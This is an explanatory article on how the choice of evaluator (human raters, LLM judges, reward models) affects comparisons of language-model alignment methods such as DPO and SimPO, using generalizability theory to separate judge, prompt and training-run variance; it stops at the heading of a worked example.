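# Evaluator Variance in Comparisons of Alignment Methods

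## How alignment methods are compared and why the evaluator matters

An alignment method is a training recipe meant to make a language model behave as people want, such as by following instructions, answering helpfully and declining harmful requests. Researchers compare two methods by training a model with each, giving both models the same prompts and having an evaluator score the outputs. The evaluator may be a person, another language model or a model that predicts human preferences. The scores depend on both the methods and the evaluator, though readers tend to attribute them to the methods alone. Two tools from educational and psychological testing help separate the two influences. Generalizability theory splits the variation in scores by source, and measurement-invariance testing checks whether different evaluators measure the same thing on the same scale.

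Alignment methods are typically compared by their benchmark scores. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) gives the example of method B being judged better than method A because B scores 7.4 on MT-Bench and A scores 7.2. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions on which a language model grades the answers out of ten.

The claim holds under a different evaluator only if several conditions are met. The gap must exceed the variation that comes from using different prompts or grading the same answers again. The new evaluator may be stricter than the old one, but it must be equally strict with both methods. Both evaluators must also respond to the quality of an answer rather than, say, its length. In addition, the 7.4 is the score of one checkpoint, a single trained model from one run of method B, and a second run might have scored 7.3. Even without these checks, a gap of 0.2 is doubtful because it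 is well below the minimum detectable difference (the smallest gap that a design can distinguish from measurement error) that Anand found for MT-Bench questions with a single judge.

### The methods

Most comparisons of alignment methods start from a base model, which has only learned to continue text. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) describes two training stages that typically follow. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In the second, preference optimization, it learns from comparisons of answers, usually two answers to the same prompt with the better one labeled.

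The classical version of the second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers first train a reward model on the comparisons to assign any answer a numerical score. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher, commonly with proximal policy optimization (PPO).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, measuring both probabilities against a reference model, typically the SFT model from which training started. Among DPO's many variants, IPO drops one of its theoretical assumptions, KTO does not need pairs, and R-DPO adds a term that discourages the model from winning comparisons by writing longer answers. *SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) removes the reference model. It rewards an answer by its average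 log probability per token and requires the better answer's reward to exceed the worse one's by a set margin.

Meng and colleagues tuned the settings of every rival method before comparing it with their own, and many of the DPO variants still did no better than plain DPO. Differences between these methods are often small, so the choice of evaluator can easily determine the result.

### Evaluators and forms of scoring

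Human raters are the usual reference point. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) used two groups of them. In the first, 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, voted on answers to a fixed set of questions. The second was the public on Chatbot Arena, a website where a user puts a question to two anonymous models and votes for the better reply.

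Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so the same researchers tested LLM judges, which are language models prompted to grade or compare answers. Reward models can also serve as evaluators outside training. In *JudgeBench* (2024), each reward model scores the two responses separately, and the response with the higher score counts as preferred.

Excluding ties, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched expert labellers on 85% of votes, while the labellers matched one another on 81%. They concluded that a strong LLM judge could stand in for people. However, agreement between GPT-4 and humans was only about 70% for models with similar win rates, and approached 100% only for models with very different ones. Comparisons between two DPO variants that share a base model and training data will usually fall near the lower end of that range.

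An evaluator can score answers in two ways. In pointwise scoring, it rates one answer at a time on a scale, such as 1 to 10. In pairwise scoring, it picks the better of two answers. A model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins against an opponent, usually a fixed baseline model.

The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models, so a full set of pairwise comparisons can require many judgments. Pointwise grades may miss subtle differences, and Zheng and colleagues warned that absolute scores are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge changes. Anand later tested both kinds of evaluation and found that judges disagreed far less about which systems were better when they compared pairs, although the order of the two answers then affected the verdict.

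### The three usual benchmarks

Many papers on new alignment methods, as Feuer and colleagues observe, rely solely or mainly on three benchmarks with LLM judges.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Score | Baseline | Usual judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | Mean rating, 1 to 10 | None | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 instructions | Win rate | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
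| Arena-Hard | 500 prompts | Win rate | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo |

Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. Every question has a follow-up, and the judge grades the answers to both, so a model's score is the mean of 160 grades.

In AlpacaEval 2, the judge returns a probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. Many papers also report a length-controlled win rate, which Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* because asking GPT-4 Turbo for more or less detail could move its win rate between 22.9% and 64.3%. The correction fits a regression to the judge's verdicts to estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were the same length.

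Arena-Hard has the most elaborate procedure. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) filtered 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries down to 500 demanding ones in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. The judge first writes its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. It judges each pair twice, swapping the order of the answers, which gives 1,000 judgments per model.

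The size of a gain depends heavily on the benchmark. With Mistral-7B as the base model, SimPO beat DPO by 6.4 points of length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and by 6.2 points on Arena-Hard. On MT-Bench, its lead was 0.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as judge and zero with GPT-4. Meng and colleagues think MT-Bench separates methods poorly because it has few questions and grades each answer individually.

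How closely a benchmark's ranking of models matches human preferences depends on the judge. Li and colleagues ran Arena-Hard with four judges, changing nothing else, and compared each ranking with the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes. The rank correlation was 0.95 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.93 for GPT-4 Turbo, but only 0.77 for Claude 3 Opus and about 0.71 for Llama 3 70B.

All of these judges are several generations old. Arena-Hard has a second version with 500 new hard prompts and 250 creative-writing prompts, for which SourcePulse's *arena-hard-auto by lmarena* lists GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 as judges. But papers still use the old versions. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), for example, compares its method with DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 and the original Arena-Hard. It also takes most of the competing methods' scores from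 the SimPO paper instead of producing new ones, which is safe only if the judge stays exactly the same.

### When a harsh evaluator matters

Suppose the original judge gave method A 7.2 and method B 7.4, and two other evaluators score the same outputs. The first scores every output one point lower than the original judge did. The second gives A the same score as the original judge but takes half a point off B for its style, perhaps its long bulleted lists.

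| | Method A | Method B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh on everything | 6.2 | 6.4 | +0.2 |
| Harsh only on B's style | 7.2 | 6.9 | −0.3 |

The uniformly harsh evaluator lowers both scores by the same amount, so the gap between the methods doesn't change. The other evaluator is milder overall but reverses the result. An evaluator's severity (its general tendency to score low or high) therefore usually has little effect on a comparison of methods. Comparisons are distorted mainly by the method-by-evaluator interaction, the extent to which the difference between methods changes with the evaluator.

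Judges can differ greatly in severity without distorting comparisons between models. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences between judges account for more than 94% of the variance in a model's MT-Bench score under the default design. This is a good reason to distrust a single score, but the gap between two models may be more reliable, because a judge that is equally harsh or lenient toward both leaves the gap unchanged.

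An evaluator's severity cancels out of a comparison only if the same evaluator scored both methods, so the habit of copying scores from other papers is dangerous. *Triple Preference Optimization* (2024) replaced Arena-Hard's default judge, GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4o. The results differed markedly from those in the SimPO paper, which the researchers attributed to the judge. Comparing scores across the two papers would therefore measure differences between the judges as well as between the methods.

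Changing the evaluator can lower every method's score and also change the ranking. Meng and colleagues had GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo grade the same methods on MT-Bench, and GPT-4 Turbo gave lower scores in every case, by 0.9 to 1.7 points. A constant drop would have left the rankings unchanged, but with Llama-3-8B as the base model, KTO lost 1.5 points and R-DPO lost only 0.9. As a result, KTO led R-DPO by 7.8 to 7.5 under GPT-4 but trailed it by 6.3 to 6.6 under GPT-4 Turbo.

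The two judges may value different things, but a swing of this size on 80 questions could also be an accident of the questions or of a single round of grading. Meng and colleagues caution that minor differences on MT-Bench may be random. Distinguishing between these explanations requires the individual scores and a way to divide up their variation, because one average per method and judge is not enough.

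### From one error term to several

Variance measures how widely scores spread, as the average squared distance from their mean. Some of that spread reflects real differences between the things measured, and the rest is error.

Classical test theory, the older approach, treats each observed score as a true score plus a single error term. It can estimate how noisy a test is, but not where the noise comes from. A tester who learns that half the variance is error still does not know whether to write more questions or hire more raters.

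Generalizability theory divides measurement error by source. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972 for educational testing, and Robert Brennan's *Generalizability Theory* (2001) is a standard reference. The object of measurement is the thing whose differences the study is meant to detect. A facet is any condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the question or the rater. A variance component is the part of the variance that comes from one facet or a combination of facets.

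*An Overview of Generalizability Theory*, a training module from the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), gives an example in which 100 people write on four prompts and two raters score every text. The total variance is 0.64, of which 0.25 comes from real differences between writers and 0.15 from some people doing better on some prompts. Differences in prompt difficulty account for 0.06, raters' general severity for 0.02, and raters' leanings towards particular writers for 0.04. The design cannot separate the remaining 0.12 into its sources. In this example, adding prompts would improve reliability more than adding a second rater, which a single error term would not show.

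In alignment comparisons, methods take the place of writers and evaluators take the place of raters. The 0.02 then corresponds to the evaluator who is harsh on everything, and the 0.04 to the one who is harsh on B. According to Anand, earlier uses of the theory on language models treated the individual test item as the object of measurement, so they measured the quality of annotation. Anand instead treated the system as the object, which is much closer to what method papers claim. However, a system in that study is a finished model with a fixed prompt set-up, and no training recipe was run twice.

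### Reliability and validity

A measurement procedure is reliable if it gives the same answer when repeated on the same thing, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. The Stanford AIMS Lab textbook chapter *Reliability* illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is perfectly reliable but still wrong. An unreliable thermometer, whose readings vary at random, cannot be accurate in any useful sense either.

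Random error raises some scores and lowers others, so its effect on the average shrinks as observations accumulate, while systematic bias shifts scores in the same direction every time and does not shrink. An evaluator's quirk can act as either, depending on what the researcher repeats. If a single judge dislikes method B's style, the bias is systematic, and adding ten thousand more prompts will not remove it. Across a large panel of judges with different tastes, the same dislike becomes one random deviation among many. It then appears in the data as method-by-evaluator interaction, which generalizability theory can measure.

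This treatment does not account for a bias shared by the whole panel. The judges may agree, and the reliability figure may look excellent, even when the answer is wrong. This is a practical worry. Feuer and colleagues asked four LLM judges to rate answers overall and on criteria including style, correctness and safety, and every judge's style ratings tracked its overall ratings almost perfectly. Agreement among such judges is weak evidence that people would also prefer method B, and establishing that requires some human evaluators.

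## Stating the claim: which methods, which evaluators, which prompts

The claim "method B beats method A" doesn't specify what counts as method B, whose judgments matter, or which prompts it covers. Researchers need to settle these points before scoring anything, because they determine whether variation in the scores counts as a finding or as error. The same scores can therefore look reliable under one reading of the claim and unreliable under another.

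### Method, configuration or checkpoint

An evaluation could measure a single checkpoint, a model in a particular configuration (with a certain system prompt, say), or a training method. The broader the thing measured, the more variation within it counts as noise.

Anand measured part of this effect with 42 systems, made from 14 models with three prompt configurations each. On MT-Bench questions, 55.7% of the variance between systems came from differences between configurations of the same model. The share was 46.7% on AlpacaEval 2, 26.1% on Arena-Hard, and zero on prompts that Anand had selected because they separated systems well.

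This matters for the generalizability coefficient, written Eρ², which is the share of variance in averaged scores that reflects real differences between the objects measured. With a single judge, the coefficient has a ceiling that no number of prompts can lift:

ceiling = σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × judge)]

When Anand treated the model, rather than the configured system, as the object of measurement, the ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404 on MT-Bench and from 0.706 to 0.567 on AlpacaEval 2. Rough arithmetic explains the MT-Bench drop. With the variance between systems set to 1, a ceiling of 0.600 implies a system-by-judge variance of about 0.67. Only 0.44 of the system variance lies between models, so if the judges disagree as much as before, the new ceiling is 0.44 / (0.44 + 0.67), or about 0.40.

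Neither figure describes alignment methods, because differences between Anand's finished models could come from size or training data as easily as from the alignment method.

### Training runs as a facet

Two runs of the same recipe produce different checkpoints because the random seed changes details such as the order of the training data. A claim about a method therefore has to treat the training run as a facet. Leaving out smaller terms, the error in a method's average score is

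σ²(run) / runs + σ²(method × prompt) / prompts + σ²(method × judge) / judges

Only more training runs reduce the first term. With one run per method, researchers can't tell a better method from a lucky seed, no matter how many judges and prompts they use.

Li (2026) trained about 240 models in a shared codebase for *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*. The main test was GSM8K, a set of school maths problems with checkable answers, so no judge added noise. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs that differed only in seed scored 16.45% and 12.43%. KTO scored 15.31%, so a comparison with one run per method could have ranked either one first.

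Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with DPO and 19 variants, running each method five times. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, and no variant significantly beat it after a correction for 19 comparisons. This is limited evidence that the methods are equal, because a worthwhile gain could easily go undetected in five runs. ORPO, a variant that merges SFT and preference learning into one stage, averaged 4.1 points more than DPO, yet that difference was not significant after the correction.

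The seed variance is itself uncertain. Li discovered that a bug had kept the data order the same whatever the seed, and 12 of the 20 methods had ended with identical training losses in all five runs. Three new DPO runs after the fix had a standard deviation of only 0.61. The two estimates have very different implications for how large a gap must be before seed luck becomes an unlikely explanation (at 95% confidence, assuming both methods vary equally):

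| Standard deviation between runs | One run per method | Five runs per method |
|---|---|---|
| 2.27 points | 6.3 points | 2.8 points |
| 0.61 points | 1.7 points | 0.8 points |

Scores from judges may vary more or less than this. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) used a judge to compare its own method, GAPO, with SimPO, and repeated the training with three new seeds, starting from Mistral-Instruct 7B. GAPO had the higher length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with all three seeds. This is encouraging, but if the two methods were equally good, GAPO would still win all three by chance one time in eight.

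### Settings and starting models

A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski et al., 2025) compares eight methods in the same two-stage pipeline. For each, it searches at least four learning rates and six values of β, a parameter that controls the strength of the preference signal. With Llama 3.1 8B, tuning β alone raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT, both designed for a single stage.

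Researchers can disagree even about which training steps belong to a method. In its original single-stage form, ORPO scored 14.8% on AlpacaEval 2, against 23.4% for DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues gave it a separate SFT stage first, it scored 24.1%. ORPO therefore either loses badly to DPO or matches it, depending on which version the name refers to.

A claim comparing two methods should specify whether their settings count as part of the methods. If the claim is about each method at its best, the tuning procedure is part of the method, and both methods need the same search budget. If it is about ordinary use, the settings are another source of variation to sample, like evaluators and prompts.

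Gorbatovski and colleagues concluded that, after tuning, the methods did about as well as DPO or worse. They found a clearer difference between two families of methods. Four of the eight methods train on the gap between the better and worse answers, while the other four push each answer's probability up or down separately. With Llama 3.1 8B, every method in the first family beat every method in the second, even when they averaged each method's three best configurations. The difference was unclear with a 3-billion-parameter model.

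The claim should also name the starting model. In Li's experiments, SimPO trailed DPO by 10 points at 1.5 billion parameters and led it by 2 at 7 billion. However, Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after fixing the seed bug, and a 2-point lead could be due to random variation between seeds.

### Which prompts

The prompts in a comparison are usually a sample, and the claim extends to prompts like them. Whether there is a gain to report can depend on how wide a range of prompts the claim covers. Li's 1.5-billion-parameter models were trained on GSM8K's training problems, and the scores of five methods spanned 19.3 points on its test problems. On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, the same five methods were within 0.54 points of one another. On general-reasoning benchmarks, the scores of six methods spanned 0.47 points.

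Some designs mix fixed and sampled elements. A researcher might treat MT-Bench's categories as the complete list of skills of interest, and the questions in each category as a sample of many possible questions. A new version of the test would then keep the categories and replace the questions.

### Fixed or random evaluators

The same distinction applies to evaluators. *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory* (Huebner, Skar and Huang, 2025) calls a facet random if its conditions represent a larger pool and fixed if they exhaust the pool. As a practical test, judges are random if a repeat of the study could use any competent judge, and fixed if it would have to use the same one.

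Treating a facet, such as the rating scales, as fixed rather than as a sample changes the reliability figure for the same data. Huebner and colleagues analysed 419 pupils' texts that two raters had marked on eight scales. Dependability was 0.89 when they treated the scales as a sample and 0.95 when they treated them as fixed. The figures differ because some pupils do better on some scales than on others. This variation counts as error if the scales are a sample, but as part of what the test is meant to measure if they are the only scales that matter. The researchers warn against fixing a facet just to get the higher number.

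In a comparison of alignment methods, the method-by-evaluator interaction is part of the result if the judge is fixed, and error if the claim is about evaluators in general. Fixing the judge therefore removes the limit that a single judge places on precision. With enough prompts, a study can measure GPT-4 Turbo's preference between two methods as precisely as needed, but the finding applies only to GPT-4 Turbo.

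*CyclicJudge* uses a fixed panel of five judges and tries to recover the average score the whole panel would give. Each judge has a constant offset from that average for a given model, and the five offsets sum to zero. If a researcher draws K of the five at random, the variance due to the draw is

(σ²(offset) / K) × (5 − K) / (5 − 1)

The full offset variance remains with one judge, 37.5% of it remains with two, and none remains with all five. Anand treats judges as random, so the corresponding term is the system-by-judge variance divided by K, the number of judges. With five judges, a fifth of that variance still remains, because a sixth judge might disagree with them all.

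Treating LLM judges as random requires a population from which they are drawn, though in practice nobody samples them at random. A reliability figure means little unless the paper names that population. Anand's main population is six current models that a practitioner might plausibly use, from two vendors and at three levels of capability. It excludes three models from the full panel of nine, including a deliberately weak judge, and that choice alone raises the MT-Bench ceiling from 0.600 to 0.798. Anand concedes that the six are not independent draws and that results for them are not evidence about the models that will replace them.

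Using a single fixed judge is sometimes well justified. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, gives the example of a safety team that is deploying GPT-5.4 and needs to know how that model behaves, not how several models behave on average. The same reasoning would apply to a company whose product uses one reward model to choose between candidate answers.

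In Messing's study of political ideology, replacing three judges with one increased the variance of the average score by 23.1% with a rating scale and by 101% with pairwise scoring. On a safety benchmark, the increase was 55%. With three judges, each judge's odd verdicts on particular items partly cancel out, but with one judge, only adding more items can reduce their effect. These percentages describe the precision of an average over items, so they do not apply directly to the gap between two methods.

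Most papers on alignment methods use GPT-4 Turbo as the judge only because earlier papers did, which is not a reason to treat the judge as fixed. They state conclusions about the method without mentioning the judge, and supporting those conclusions requires an analysis that treats evaluators as a random factor.

### One population or three

The argument for pooling humans, LLM judges and reward models is that a better answer should be better whoever scores it. If all three are imperfect measures of the same quality, disagreement between them is ordinary measurement error. Pooling also gives a single reliability figure, which suits a claim that one method is simply better.

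The argument against pooling human raters, reward models and LLM judges is that they are not interchangeable. A researcher repeating a study that used human raters would not accept reward models as substitutes. The types are also few enough to list completely, so evaluator type is a fixed facet, with individual evaluators as random draws within each type. Pooling also hides a choice of weights, since a simple average over 2 people and 18 LLM judges gives the LLM judges 90% of the weight.

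Anand's analysis of SummEval, a collection of ratings of machine-written summaries, suggests that types of evaluator can differ widely in how well their raters agree about which systems are good. The analysis divides the rater-by-system variance by the variance between systems, so a lower ratio means better agreement. The ratio was 0.07–0.13 for LLM judges, 0.34 for experts and 0.67 for crowd workers, so a single pooled figure would not accurately describe any of these groups. However, SummEval is old and Anand used only one of its rating dimensions, which may make agreement among the LLM judges look better than it is.

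Three strata are the safer default. Multivariate generalizability theory, which Huebner and colleagues apply to their rating scales, estimates separate variance components for each level of a fixed facet, as well as the correlation between levels, corrected for measurement error. Two of their scales correlated at 1.00, meaning that they ranked the texts identically, while others correlated at less than 0.60. A correlation near 1 between the human and LLM strata would justify pooling them to rank methods. If the correlation were low, the two groups would favour different methods, and the paper should report them separately. Estimating this correlation requires comparing far more than two methods.

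"Humans" also needs defining, because different people answer different questions:

- Experts can tell whether medical advice or a proof is correct, which makes them the natural choice for claims about accuracy or safety.
- Crowd workers are cheaper, but they are judging answers to questions they never asked.
- Users are the right population for a claim about what people prefer in practice. On Chatbot Arena they bring their own questions, so differences between users are hard to separate from differences between prompts.

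### Ranking methods or meeting a standard

Deciding which of two methods is better involves relative error. Deciding whether a method meets a standard, such as an average safety rating of at least 4 out of 5, involves absolute error, which is larger. If every judge scores both methods on the same prompts, the errors in a method's average score (leaving aside variation between training runs) are

relative error = σ²(method × prompt) / prompts + σ²(method × judge) / judges + σ²(residual) / (prompts × judges)

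absolute error = relative error + σ²(prompt) / prompts + σ²(judge) / judges + σ²(prompt × judge) / (prompts × judges)

The extra terms in absolute error are prompt difficulty, judge severity and the tendency of some judges to be harsh on some prompts, all of which cancel out when methods are compared. The coefficient Eρ² uses relative error. Its counterpart for absolute decisions is the index of dependability, Φ, which Huebner and colleagues used for the pupils' texts.

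Two of the models that *CyclicJudge* scored on MT-Bench illustrate the difference:

| Judge | GPT-5.2 | Llama 3.3 70B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.91 | 7.87 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.81 | 8.71 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 6.90 | 1.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 8.58 | 1.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.49 | 7.26 | 1.23 |

GPT-5.2 comes out ahead with all five judges, though only barely with two. But if it needed a score of 8.5 to pass, it would pass with three judges and fail with two.

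Win rates are of limited use for absolute decisions, because they can show that a method meets a standard only if the baseline model defines that standard.

### Three versions of one claim

The table gives three versions of the claim that method B beats method A. All three concern relative error.

| Claim | Evaluators | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint of B beats this checkpoint of A on everyday instructions, according to GPT-4 Turbo | One fixed judge | One checkpoint per method and a large sample of prompts, with both checkpoints answering every prompt |
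| With Llama 3.1 8B and a given preference dataset, B beats A according to current LLM judges | Random draws from one stated population | Several training runs per method, equal tuning, and several judges from different vendors scoring every run on the same prompts |
| B is a better alignment method than A | Random draws within each of three strata | All of the above for several starting models, datasets and kinds of prompt, plus several human raters of a stated kind and several reward models |

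A standard AlpacaEval 2 result supports the first claim. *Learning Where It Matters* partly supports the second, since it repeats the training but uses only one benchmark. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), a study of how to choose training pairs for online DPO, is a partial model for how to support the third. Its experiments cover a grid of models, datasets, judges and seeds, and it reports the variance across seeds as well as the mean.

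## Collecting crossed scores and estimating the variance components

Measuring how much a gain depends on the evaluator requires more than one evaluator. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, points out that the judge's variance component can't be estimated from one judge with one prompt. The judge's errors merge with the other components, and no later calculation can separate them. In a comparison of alignment methods, a single judge's preference for method B would look like part of B's quality.

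### The crossed design

A design is crossed if every evaluator scores every method's output on every prompt. The researcher generates the outputs once, stores them and shows all evaluators the same text. Each evaluator's severity then cancels out when the researcher compares the methods.

The number of judgments in a crossed design grows quickly. Three methods, 200 prompts, five LLM judges, two presentation orders and three repeats require 18,000 judgments. One experiment in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) took 66,560 calls with only two judges and 40 items, because it crossed them with 48 judging prompts, two temperature settings, both orders and four repeats.

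Researchers can repeat a measurement by having a judge score the same output again, which measures the judge's inconsistency, or by generating a new output from the same checkpoint, which measures how much the model's answers vary. *CyclicJudge* used ten answers per MT-Bench question and estimated the variance between answers at 0.27 for Qwen 2.5 7B and zero for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Many researchers studying alignment methods train models of about Qwen's size, so they have good reason to sample several answers.

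Pairwise judges should see each pair in both orders, because averaging the two verdicts balances out any advantage for the answer shown first. This advantage would cancel without averaging if it helped every method equally, but in Anand's pairwise data its size varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 percentage points.

A researcher can test the whole procedure by including a comparison with no real difference. Anand generated extra sets of answers from each of twelve systems under identical settings and compared sets from the same system. The usual protocol wrongly found a difference in 2.5% of these comparisons.

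### Incomplete human ratings

People can seldom score everything, so the way a study shares out the work among raters matters. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, simulated different arrangements using almost 140,000 ratings of machine-translated segments by professional translators. Applied to alignment methods, their three arrangements would be:

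| Who rates what | Effect on the comparison |
|---|---|
| One rater scores all methods' outputs for a given prompt | The rater's severity cancels, including any special harshness on that kind of prompt |
| Each rater scores equally many outputs from each method, on different prompts | General severity cancels, but reactions to particular prompts do not |
| No rule | A lenient rater may receive mostly one method's outputs and raise its score |

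Riley and colleagues strongly recommend the first arrangement. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) gives the same advice for comparing translation systems. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) goes further and has the same three annotators rate every system's translation of a document.

On a fixed budget, Riley and colleagues would collect only one rating per output and spend the savings on more documents. This works well for ranking systems but poorly for studying raters. With one rater per prompt, a method's strength on particular prompts can't be separated from the rater's reaction to particular outputs. Estimating the method-by-rater interaction then requires comparing raters who saw different prompts, which adds noise. A reasonable compromise is for all raters to score a shared subset of prompts and divide the rest among themselves.

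Adjusting the scores afterwards is only a partial remedy. Z-scoring subtracts a rater's mean from each of their ratings and divides the result by their standard deviation. Riley and colleagues recommend it weakly, because it helps most when the study has ignored their other advice. But if a rater happened to receive mostly the best method's outputs, subtracting that rater's mean removes some of the method's real advantage.

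### Putting reward-model scores on a common scale

A reward model's scores have no natural zero. Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring answer 1 to answer 2 depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) shows that the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. For example, a reward model might give two answers 2.1 and 0.4 on one prompt, and −3.0 and −4.7 on another. The gap is 1.7 both times, so the higher-scoring answer has the same predicted chance of being preferred, about 85%.

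These shifts cancel if both methods answer the same prompts. Differences in scale are a bigger problem, because a gap of 1.7 from one reward model may correspond to a gap of 0.3 from another. If uncorrected, these differences would look like disagreement about the methods.

The simplest solution is to turn the rewards into win rates. For each prompt, the researcher counts a win if the method's answer gets a higher reward than a fixed baseline answer. The result has the same units as win rates from people and LLM judges, provided they used the same baseline. Putting the difference between the two rewards into the formula above gives a probability instead. The probability preserves the strength of each preference, but using it assumes that the reward model's probabilities are accurate.

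If the other evaluators gave ratings, the researcher can subtract each prompt's average score and divide by the standard deviation of what remains, separately for each evaluator. But this gives every evaluator the same spread of scores, even one that can barely distinguish between the methods.

Rating scales with different ranges are easier to convert. Anand multiplies a difference by 5 / (highest possible score − lowest possible score) to express it on a 0–5 scale, so a gain of 0.2 on MT-Bench becomes 0.11. But Anand does not convert win rates into ratings, because the two measure different things. Researchers should therefore choose one format for all evaluators before collecting scores.

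### Failures during collection

When Anand first collected repeat scores, 99.8% of the repeat cells contained exact copies because the service that passed requests to the judges was storing and reusing old responses. This made the judges look perfectly consistent and gave a residual variance of zero. Anand found the fault only because the logs included an identifier for each response. Recording the model version, time and exact prompt as well makes other faults easier to trace.

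The other problem was that some judges returned empty answers, because they reason before they reply and Anand had set a token limit that left room for little more than a score. A judge can drop out of the data this way while the paper still lists it as part of the panel. When Anand repeated the MT-Bench experiment with the benchmark's own, longer grading prompt, one judge failed so often that it had to be removed, along with 12 of the 50 questions. To keep the comparison fair, Anand reanalysed both versions using only the systems, questions and judges they had in common.

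Missing scores are rarely spread evenly. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark 210 short answers against checklists and obtained usable verdicts for 180. All 30 failures came from three questions, two of which had no usable verdicts at all. In a comparison of alignment methods, failures might cluster on long answers or refusals, where methods often differ most. Researchers should count the valid scores for every combination of method and evaluator before analysing them.

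The outputs can be incomplete too. About 15% of the answers in Anand's study hit the length limit and broke off, which penalised wordy systems.

### The score model

Each score is the sum of an overall mean and eight effects:

X = μ + m + p + e + mp + me + pe + mpe + ε

Here m stands for the method, p for the prompt and e for the evaluator, and pairs or triples of letters stand for interactions. Each effect has mean zero and its own variance component, such as σ²(me).

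| Effect | Meaning | Role in a comparison of methods |
|---|---|---|
| m | One method is better than another | The signal |
| p | Some prompts get lower scores | Cancels |
| e | Some evaluators are more severe | Cancels |
| pe | An evaluator is harsh on certain prompts | Cancels |
| mp | A method does well on certain prompts | Error, which more prompts reduce |
| me | An evaluator favours a method in general | Error, which only more evaluators reduce |
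| mpe | An evaluator likes a method's answer to one prompt | Error, which more prompts or evaluators reduce |
| ε | Scores change when the same evaluator tries again | Error, which more of anything reduces |

Riley and colleagues' study of translation raters illustrates the difference between me and mpe. They measured how closely pairs of English–Chinese raters agreed on the ranking of translation systems. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was only 0.29 on single documents but 0.85 over all the documents a pair had shared, because most of the disagreement concerned individual translations and averaged out. Among English–German raters, the correlation rose only from 0.40 to 0.69. The method-by-evaluator interaction (me) is the disagreement that would remain however many documents the raters shared.

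*CyclicJudge* uses a different model and fits it to one system at a time. Its judge variance therefore combines severity with the judge's leaning towards that system, so we cannot tell from it how much of that variance would cancel when two systems are compared.

The model above leaves out the training run, so a claim about methods needs the run variance as a further source of error.

### Error, reliability and the single-evaluator ceiling

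Subtracting method B's average score from method A's removes the p, e and pe effects and leaves the real difference, along with error from mp, me, mpe and ε. Averaging n independent effects divides their variance by n, so with n_p prompts, n_e evaluators and n_r repeats, the relative error variance of one method's average is

σ²(δ) = σ²(mp)/n_p + σ²(me)/n_e + σ²(mpe)/(n_p n_e) + σ²(ε)/(n_p n_e n_r)

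The generalizability coefficient is then

Eρ² = σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(δ)]

A difference between two methods contains the error of both averages, so its variance is 2σ²(δ). The minimum detectable difference is 1.96 times the standard error of that difference:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ))

Adding prompts shrinks every term of σ²(δ) except σ²(me)/n_e, which does not contain n_p. With one evaluator and unlimited prompts, σ²(δ) falls to σ²(me), so the single-evaluator ceiling is σ²(m) / [σ²(m) + σ²(me)].

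The MDD has a matching floor of 1.96 × √(2σ²(me)). On a 0–5 scale, Anand's MDD for MT-Bench questions was 0.63 with 30 questions and 0.54 with 80. The variance components imply a floor of about 0.47 with a single judge.

The MDD is usually easier to estimate well than Eρ², because its formula leaves out σ²(m). Anand had 42 systems, yet the bootstrap interval for the variance between them, σ²(m), was wider than the estimate. The interval for the MDD extended only about 7% either side of its estimate.

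Eρ² also depends on which methods the study includes. Adding a very bad method raises σ²(m), and therefore Eρ², without making it easier to separate the two best. Zhu showed a similar effect with KR-20, an older reliability coefficient. In simulations with a judge whose error rate was fixed at 4.72%, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending only on how much the answers differed in quality.

### A worked example

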